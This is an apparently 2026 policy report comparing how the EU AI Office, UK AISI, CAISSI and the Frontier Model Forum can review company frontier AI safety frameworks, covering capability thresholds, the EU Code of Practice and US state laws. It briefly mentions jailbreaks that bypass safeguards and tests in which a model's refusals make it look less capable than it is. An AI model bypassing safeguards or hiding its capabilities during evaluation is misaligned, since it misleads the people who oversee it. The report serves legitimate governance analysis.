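# Who should review frontier AI safety frameworks: the EU AI Office, the UK and US government institutes, and the Frontier Model Forum

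## What a safety framework is and what reviewing one involves

A frontier AI safety framework is a written policy in which a company that builds the most capable AI models sets out which severe dangers it tests for, how capable a model must be before extra precautions apply, and who in the company decides. The dangers include help with biological weapons or with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Frameworks mostly don't cover everyday faults like wrong answers. They are also called frontier safety policies, and most companies have their own name for theirs, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In this report, review means any outside check on a framework or on how a company uses it.

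### The parts of a framework

Frameworks vary in length and strictness but have much the same parts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

A framework first names its risk domains. The three most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which models do the work of AI researchers and so speed up the development of stronger models. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere, a smaller developer, concentrates on malware, child abuse material and discriminatory outputs.

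For each domain, the company then describes a capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do for the risk to become severe. Structured tests, called evaluations, show how close a model is to the threshold. They have to draw out the most that the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users for misuse, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this pairing of a threshold with a response an "if-then commitment". The last part of the framework, governance, covers who approves a release, who hears about problems, and how the company may change the policy.

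For example, a hypothetical company recruits 100 people with biology degrees but no laboratory experience and gives them a harmless planning task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Half can use the new model, while the others can use only a search engine. If the group with the model succeeds more than twice as often, the model has crossed the threshold, and the company cannot release it until a filter on biology questions has withstood 200 hours of attacks by hired experts.

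Real thresholds are rarely so exact. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. OpenAI's was "meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's was based on the additional harm expected compared with a world without generative AI. A model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds but not another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that when nobody can compare or audit thresholds, a company can claim to meet commitments like its competitors' while using weaker thresholds, which puts pressure on the competitors to weaken theirs.

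Some thresholds have not been set yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic lists capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but puts off defining either the threshold or the safeguard until a later version. That may be sensible, given how little anyone knows about future models, but a reviewer must then judge a promise to decide later. METR found that in December 2025 all twelve frameworks contained deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but only nine had capability thresholds and only eight had conditions for halting development.

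### From company policy to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one in September of that year. Other developers followed voluntarily. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a framework, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not published a framework when twelve others had.

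Parts of that promise are now law. The EU AI Act puts safety duties on providers of systemic-risk models (by presumption, those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations), and the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. New York and Illinois have since approved similar bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares them with the European rules. Under all of these laws, companies still choose their own thresholds, so a California developer that writes a weak framework and follows it may well be within the law.

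### Six tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI itself had written the threshold, judged the model against it, and chosen the stronger safeguards that followed. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the framework.

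An outsider who wanted to check such a decision would face six different jobs. In the invented biology example they look like this:

- Writing the criteria. Before anyone can mark a framework, somebody has to decide what a good one contains: whether it must cover biology, say, and whether its thresholds must be measurable.
- Obtaining the documents. The reviewer needs the trial results and the experts' attack report as well as the framework, and needs the version in force on the day of release. This is less trivial than it sounds. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards.
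- Judging adequacy, which means asking whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it to the letter. Perhaps a doubling of the success rate is too late a trigger. Perhaps experts with 200 hours find less than a patient attacker with a year.
- Testing. Somebody repeats the trial with novices, or attacks the filter, instead of taking the company's word for the result.
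- Checking adherence. Did the company run the trial before the release or after it? Did the experts attack for 200 hours, or for 120?
- Acting on failure. If it was 120, somebody has to order a remedy, impose a fine or at least tell the public.

A framework's adequacy is easy to confuse with a company's adherence to it. A company can keep every promise in a weak framework, or break a promise in a strong one without causing harm. The Seoul text lists the two separately, and signatories must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing each.

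Neither kind of check was well established when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February. It found few outside assessments of whether companies complied with their frameworks, partly because most frameworks were new, public information was scarce and no standard audit existed. On adequacy, it found no established way to validate, before a release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable. Researchers and campaigners have partly filled this gap by grading what companies publish. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, says the leading companies' frameworks are fuller than before but have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide.

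### The four bodies and their names

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it in early 2024. The office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, can demand documents from them, and, as CSIS notes, can designate a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk. It is the only one of the four bodies that can compel a developer to act.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a government taskforce and took its present form after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes the institute as the first government-backed AI safety body in the world. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. It tests models before and after release with the developers' agreement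 and cannot force a company to take part.

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the American counterpart and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, without regulatory authority, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate based on voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards.

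Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023 as a non-profit industry body. It answers to its member companies, which fund it, and has no legal power.

Both government institutes changed their names in 2025, so older documents use different ones. Early that year, the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name to signal a wider interest in cyber threats and hostile uses of AI; the initials stayed the same. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "Safety" from its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents the change as a break with regulation that had held innovators back.

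The longer name CAISSI almost certainly comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order applies throughout the executive branch but does not change the legal definition (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The centre's job seems not to have changed either, since its current list of duties matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so state and federal documents about the same models now use different terms.

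The table sets the six tasks against these bodies, with a column for others that do part of the work.

| Task | AI Office | UK AISI | CAISSI | FMF | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Uses the Code of Practice as a yardstick | Publishes test methods | Writes voluntary guidelines | Publishes briefs on what frameworks contain | Standards bodies, state legislatures |
| Documents | Can demand them | Sees what developers share | Sees what developers share | Sees what members share | Some US states require publication |
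| Adequacy | Can judge it under the AI Act | No formal role | No formal role | No formal role | Researchers and campaigners grade published texts |
| Testing | Can evaluate models under the AI Act | Tests by agreement | Tests by agreement, mainly for national security risks | Does no testing of its own | Private evaluators |
| Adherence | Can investigate | No formal role | No formal role | No formal role | External auditors |
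| Enforcement | Fines, through the Commission | None | None | None | State attorneys general |

An entry in the table shows only that a body has a role or a power, not how much the body uses it. Some of the American work is also still in draft. In November 2026, for instance, CAISSI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with a comment period that runs to February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives its user, which the invented trial with 100 novices was meant to measure.

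### What makes a good reviewer

Whether a body should have a task depends on more than whether it has the task now. Six tests apply:

- Legal authority: can it oblige a developer to hand over papers, admit testers or hold back a release?
- Access: what does it see in practice? This can be more than the law requires, or less than a company has promised.
- Expertise, which differs by task. Attacking a filter takes security researchers. Establishing whether a company followed its own procedure takes people who can read minutes and interview staff.
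- Independence: can it reach an unwelcome verdict without losing money, access or political support?
- Capacity: does it have enough people and computing power to finish before a release, for every developer and not just one?
- Secrecy: can it protect unreleased models, trade secrets, and test results that would serve an attacker as instructions?

No body scores well on all six tests, and strength on one can mean weakness on another. UK AISI has the expertise to break a filter, but it needs the developer's consent to get the model. At the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. Access has improved since, and the OECD's entry lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among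 the developers whose models the institute evaluates. But a tester that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to be tactful in public. This does little harm to testing, because the developer also wants to know what is broken, but it would seriously weaken a body that had to announce broken promises.

The AI Office has roughly the opposite difficulty. It can insist on an answer, but a company that faces a fine has every reason to answer only what it is asked. Engineers may well speak more freely to a tester who cannot punish their employer.

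CAISI's mandate includes work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which should help it judge whether a model's advice on weapons is dangerous. CAISI is also industry's main point of contact in the government and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It would therefore be somewhat awkward for CAISI to test an American model for the AI Office, and CAISI would be an odd choice to judge an American company against the EU's Code of Practice.

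The FMF knows what developers can realistically do because they are its members, and this knowledge is valuable for drafting criteria. If the FMF also checked adherence, it would be reporting on the companies that fund it.

Private auditors are the main alternative to all four. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for audits by outside organisations with deep and secure access to companies' non-public information. It says that developers should not assess their own work and that governments alone may lack the expertise, capacity and agility to do it. Such an auditor could find out about the missing 80 hours, but it would need some protection from the client that hired it, and somebody else would have to act on the finding.

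## Writing the criteria: the Frontier Model Forum, the EU Code and standards bodies

Anyone can write criteria for a good safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the risk management organisation SaferAI grades twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria it drew up, but no company has to meet them. Other texts have more influence on what companies do. The FMF's members jointly write its reports, and independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign. Standards committees work more slowly, but governments can later turn their texts into law.

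### How the Frontier Model Forum works

The FMF's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member. Representatives of the members sit on its board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, four of whom work in policy or public affairs, and gives revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million. The forum has a policy against lobbying.

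Experts from the Frontier Model Forum's member companies and some outsiders meet in four workstreams, which cover biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. They publish short issue briefs and longer technical reports. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 briefs and five reports since October 2023, including one on third-party assessments.

Members also exchange information privately. A March 2025 agreement lets them tell one another about flaws in their safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate their models, and dangerous abilities they have found. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards) and used the exchange to develop guidance on how models should answer risky questions about biology and hacking. The forum had not published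 that guidance at the time, so outsiders could see only part of the material members use.

The forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which its founding members and several philanthropists set up in late 2023 to provide $12 million for research. In November 2025 the fund awarded 11 grants worth more than $5.2 million. It had earlier supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. The criteria need tests like this because a threshold such as "significant help to novices" is of little use until somebody can measure the help.

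According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must have published its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of funding. The forum can presumably turn away a company that fails to meet these requirements. But the page contains no procedure for disciplining or expelling a member later, and the members make up the board that would have to do it. The forum's reports describe how members' frameworks differ, but it has not published a verdict on any of them.

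### What the forum's reports leave open

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) usefully distinguishes two thresholds. A model that reaches the capability threshold needs extra safeguards, and it meets the "acceptable deployment threshold" when the risk remaining with those safeguards in place is low enough for release.

The same report describes an unresolved disagreement about what to compare a model with. A company can use a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, or it can count only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to that of the tools people already have. The marginal method has a weakness the forum calls "risk creep". Suppose that 10% of amateurs who attempt a certain attack succeed, and that every company refuses to release a model that would raise this rate by more than five percentage points. Four companies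 then release models one after another, each adding four points. Every model passes, but the success rate rises to 26%. The second model would have failed against a fixed baseline of 10%, because it brought the total increase to eight points.

A fixed baseline may lead a careful company to hold back a model while a careless competitor releases one just as dangerous. In the framework versions surveyed in June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared models with existing tools. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor had released a similar model without comparable protection, provided that it said so publicly and the overall risk did not meaningfully rise. The Frontier Model Forum called for more harmonised practice but did not choose between these approaches.

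The companies agree more closely about cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that most frameworks use versions of two thresholds: the model significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out whole attacks by itself. As with biology, the thresholds depend on words such as "significant". The report acknowledges that developers must use their own judgment about how much help is significant, and suggests that a consensus on the term might be useful in future.

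The report also found little agreement on what counts as a well-defended target. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had met its Critical threshold, which involves attacks on many well-protected systems. The forum had apparently still not published a common definition of a well-defended target that outsiders could use to check the claim.

### How independent experts drafted the Code

The European Commission had thirteen independent experts draft the whole Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Three working groups, on risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, were behind the Safety and Security chapter. *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), by SaferAI's founder, Campos, names the nine people who ran them. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, and people who had helped to set up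 or run the UK's institute.

Companies took a large part in the drafting process but did not write the text. The drafters went through four drafts in about ten months, and Campos counts more than ten workshops with model providers. Civil society groups and other experts also commented. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped key performance indicators, which would have given reviewers something specific to measure under each commitment. It strengthened the reporting commitments instead and said not to expect indicators in the final version. As a result, the Code depends heavily on what companies report about themselves and on how well reviewers read those reports.

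The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and later confirmed, together with the AI Board, that it was an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta declined to sign, which makes it the only FMF member outside the Code.

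A company that does not sign the Code still has to obey the Act, but must show by other means that it does. Signing is supposed to reduce the administrative burden and increase legal certainty. METR (2025) also drew mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter for a template that any developer can copy when writing a new framework.

Rules for AI date quickly. On the day the Code was published, the chairs and vice-chairs of its safety chapter asked the Commission to set up regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. In their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also asked the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews. They were worried about scope too, because they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing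 threshold within a few years.

The criteria can change somewhat without the Code being redrafted, because it requires every signatory to keep its framework "state-of-the-art". Campos expects the AI Office to update the meaning of that term from time to time. This flexibility gives the office considerable influence over criteria it did not write. Signatories can at least use a taskforce, which the office chairs, to discuss how to apply the Code.

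### NIST guidance and formal standards

The United States has no equivalent of the Code. CAISI's guidance covers parts of the problem. NIST's list includes documents on the statistics of model evaluations, monitoring models after release, and preparing for incidents during training and testing, as well as the draft on measuring uplift. A draft guideline on managing the risk of misuse, written when the centre was the AI Safety Institute, came closest to a general account of what a developer should do. CAISI shares the work on standards with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which had a major role in it, according to slides from NIST (2026).

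ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, says that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, the American body with the most practical power over a release uses criteria that nobody outside it can read.

Formal standards may fill some of the gap. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes a project called INCITS 594, which aims to produce a standard for managing the risks particular to frontier AI. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, publicly supports the project, and the forum contributes to standards work. A 1995 law directs federal agencies to use voluntary standards wherever possible, and the government can make such a standard compulsory by referring to it in law (ANSI, 2025). Language from an FMF brief could therefore end up in a regulation, with a standards committee as the main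 check.

Similarly, in Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act lets developers rely on the Code until the European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. A developer that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply. The Code also allows signatories to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects.

The existing international standards predate frontier AI safety frameworks. ISO 31000 covers risk management in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found that the companies' frameworks had useful features that the standards mostly lacked, such as capability thresholds, early tests that need few resources and trigger fuller ones, and testing by outsiders. The standards were better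 at making organisations explain themselves, because they require them to define risk, give reasons for their criteria and connect test results to actual harm. But the standards are often abstract, and ISO reviews them only every five years.

### One criterion in three texts

The justification of thresholds illustrates the difference well. A company must decide what level of danger is unacceptable, and a reviewer will want to know why it chose that level.

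| Text | What a company should do | Who receives the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| FMF reports | Set thresholds in advance, using its own judgment about how much uplift is acceptable | Nobody in particular |
| Code of Practice | Include "a description and justification of the systemic risk acceptance criteria" | The AI Office |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Consider how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, keep measurements consistent, and account for combined risks | Nobody by default, as the standard is guidance |

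Under the FMF's approach, the invented company that draws the line at a doubling of novices' success rate can say that it judges a doubling to be significant. Under the Code, it has to write down a reason. It might write that a trial with only 50 people in each group could easily miss a smaller difference. That is a real reason, but it is statistical and unrelated to how many people might die.

The standard's factors lead to harder questions about how many people would try to make the pathogen, how many more of them would succeed, how bad the result would be, and what would happen if somebody used two companies' models together. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks rarely connect their thresholds to the likelihood and severity of harm, and give few explicit reasons for choosing them. Anthropic was among the clearest, explaining that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on American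 rules for handling dangerous biological material.

The Code's wording does not settle whether the statistical reason would be good enough. But as Campos explains, the Code requires companies to estimate the risk, at least in rough ranges, as well as give reasons. In an example from his talk, a company might estimate a 1% to 10% chance that somebody uses its model to kill more than a thousand people. A regulator can ask why the company finds a figure like that acceptable, which is difficult to do with the word "significant".

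None of the three texts sets an acceptable level of risk. Aviation, by contrast, usually limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. But aircraft makers have decades of records on how parts fail, while AI developers have little more than expert opinion, so a precise limit for AI might give false comfort at present. Still, as long as the criteria let each company set its own level, whoever reads the company's justification has to decide whether it is good enough.

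### Should companies write the criteria?

The best reason to let companies write the criteria is that they know the most. They have run the tests, seen which ones fail, and watched how people misuse their models. Even the Code's drafters needed more than ten workshops with them, and Campos, who admires the Code, says that few people understand frontier AI and even fewer know how to manage its risks.

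Companies can also move fast. The FMF has issued 23 briefs and reports in less than three years, well within one review cycle for an ISO standard. But these have mostly been descriptive. The question of baselines was still open in June 2025, as was the meaning of "significant" in February 2026. The Code's drafters produced a complete text in under a year, even though they had to listen to companies, campaigners and lawyers. Speed is therefore a good argument for having companies write the criteria instead of ISO, but a rather weak one for preferring them to the Code's drafters.

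The main objection is that companies will set standards they already meet. Campos says that before the Code they were "cherry picking" practices, with one covering persuasion, another covering cyberattacks, and none the best on every point. He also says Anthropic dropped insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its mind about the risk. Campos suspects it was also not ready to meet the old standard, though he says he prefers a changed commitment to a broken one. An outsider can hardly tell which explanation is right, which is a good reason not to let a company write its standard alone.

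Writing criteria jointly makes it harder for one company to choose an unusually weak standard, but it does not help when every company's framework has the same gap. For example, the Frontier Model Forum itself noticed that frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers and generally have no thresholds for help to highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the greatest harm.

Defenders of industry authorship can reply that the independent experts are not very separate from industry or from one another. SaferAI grades companies' frameworks and also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company. Campos and Marta Ziosi, one of the experts who ran the Code's working groups, are both co-authors of the Oxford comparison with standards. Such overlap is to be expected in a small field, and it is a milder problem than a company's interest in releasing its own product. But it makes agreement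 between the Code, the ratings and the academic work weaker evidence than it looks.

The Frontier Model Forum claims only part of the job of writing the criteria. In its report on thresholds, it says that developers can be open about their choices, but that deciding which risks are acceptable in return for which benefits "requires inclusive public discourse". That seems right, because companies are well placed to define a jailbreak or design a trial, but not to decide what chance of a mass-casualty attack the public should bear.

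### Antitrust limits

American companies also have a legal reason to be careful about joint rules. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply. Agreeing on a common way to measure danger is usually legally safe. In late 2026, for instance, the forum published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out a scale for rating how serious a cyber jailbreak is, and invited comments until 21 December. If all six members promised to withhold any model above a certain score, the legal risk would be much greater, because the promise would limit what customers could buy. This may be partly why the forum's reports describe practices and seldom commit anyone to them.

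On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Three of the four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

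The forum has asked for something more modest. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that companies needed clear guidance on which security information they could share under antitrust and export control law. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce (2026) question for *AI & Antitrust* also welcomed guidance from regulators, though they opposed a formal exemption.

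Guidance would make it easier to share information about threats, but it would do less for a commitment that makes sense only if competitors make it too. Google's framework, in the version the FMF surveyed, said that Google's adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because a safeguard loses much of its value when a competitor offers the same ability without it. The companies cannot safely settle that by private agreement, but a legislature or regulator can impose the same duty on all of them.

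## Obtaining the documents: what each authority must be shown, and when

A reviewer can do little with good criteria without seeing the framework, the test results and the incident reports. The AI Office has the strongest claim to these documents. California's authorities can expect much less, and the duties in New York and Illinois begin only in 2027 or 2028. UK AISI, CAISSI (formerly CAISI) and the FMF see only what companies agree to share.

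### The AI Act and the standing of the Code

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model and its physical infrastructure; and report serious incidents without undue delay.

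Neither article mentions a safety framework. The framework, the report on each model and most of the exact deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. A signatory that sends a report a week late has therefore departed from the Code without necessarily breaking the Act, though it would find it harder to cite the Code as proof of compliance.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

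### What a signatory sends the AI Office

A signatory must approve its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text. It must send later versions on the same terms, each with a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The office should therefore easily be able to tell which version of a company's framework was in force on a given day.

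At least once a year, a signatory must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework, and list any breaches and the reasons for them. The Code does not require the company to send this assessment to the AI Office, so the office would have to know to ask for it. That is a pity, because a company's own list of breaches would be the obvious place to start checking adherence.

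The Model Report is due by the day of release and is much more detailed. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it has left, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning. The report also includes all relevant test results, a description of how the company ran the tests, any available reports from outside evaluators, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

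It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more if five are not enough. In the invented biology trial, the office would see some of the novices' conversations with the model as well as the success rates. If the novices failed mainly because the model kept refusing harmless questions, the office could see that in the conversations. The success rate alone would make the model look incapable, even though a user who got past the refusals might do much better.

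A report that arrives on release day gives the AI Office no guaranteed time to read it before the public can use the model. If the office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and complete it up to 15 business days later. The interim report must contain the company's reasons for going ahead with the release, but not the full test results.

After release, the company must update the report if something seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it also sends an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed.

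Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

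The company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

A company outside the Code, such as Meta, must still notify the Commission, and it must report serious incidents "without undue delay" rather than within a fixed number of days. It must also keep technical documentation to provide if the AI Office asks, and show that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means. It could do this by going through the Code measure by measure and explaining what it does instead. Article 55 does not require it to deliver a Model Report on release day, so the office has to request more of the information itself.

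### California, New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws largely fit this description, but Illinois also requires an audit, and the laws differ in what the state itself receives.

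| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Published | Framework; transparency report on each new model | The same | The same |
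| Sent to the state | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use; a disclosure statement | Incident reports; a disclosure to the state |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

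The computing threshold in California and New York is ten times the European one. In California, a developer above that threshold but below the revenue threshold does not need a framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) still requires it to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents.

Large developers' transparency reports, due by the day of release, must also summarise the company's risk assessments and their results and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. California and New York word their framework requirements slightly differently, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, describes the required frameworks as identical. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026) requires one "in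 detail" of how the developer "handles" it, so New York could reasonably expect a fuller document.

Neither California nor New York requires companies to send the state their frameworks. Officials can read them on the companies' websites, like anyone else. New York may change this, since Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows the state's new AI office to consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks. California's SB 53 contains no similar provision.

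Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The AI Office may not receive this information. AI companies use their strongest models to write code and do research, sometimes long before release. The Code requires a Model Report only when a company puts a model on the European market, so California could be the first to learn about a dangerous model that a company has not released. However, the company writes the summary, and it may not reveal much.

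New York's law requires similar summaries. Its office is part of the Department of Financial Services, and the disclosure statement looks like a financial regulator's form. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The statement must list the company's main owners, its addresses, three contacts and anything else the office requires. The company must renew it every two years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. Large developers also pay for the office's work in proportionate shares.

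The states differ most clearly in their deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days from discovery. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine, or reasonably believe, that an incident has happened, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, lists this among the marked differences between New York's law and California's. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

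California also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal group copied the weights of a model that can break into well-protected systems but had not yet used them, the company would have five days to tell the AI Office under the Code. In California, it would probably have nothing to report until somebody was hurt or the thieves caused a catastrophe, when the warning would be much less useful. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

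Illinois signed its law on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after industry pressure, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

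In all three states, the attorney general brings the case when a developer breaks these rules. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* gives New York's penalties, and Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives those in Illinois.

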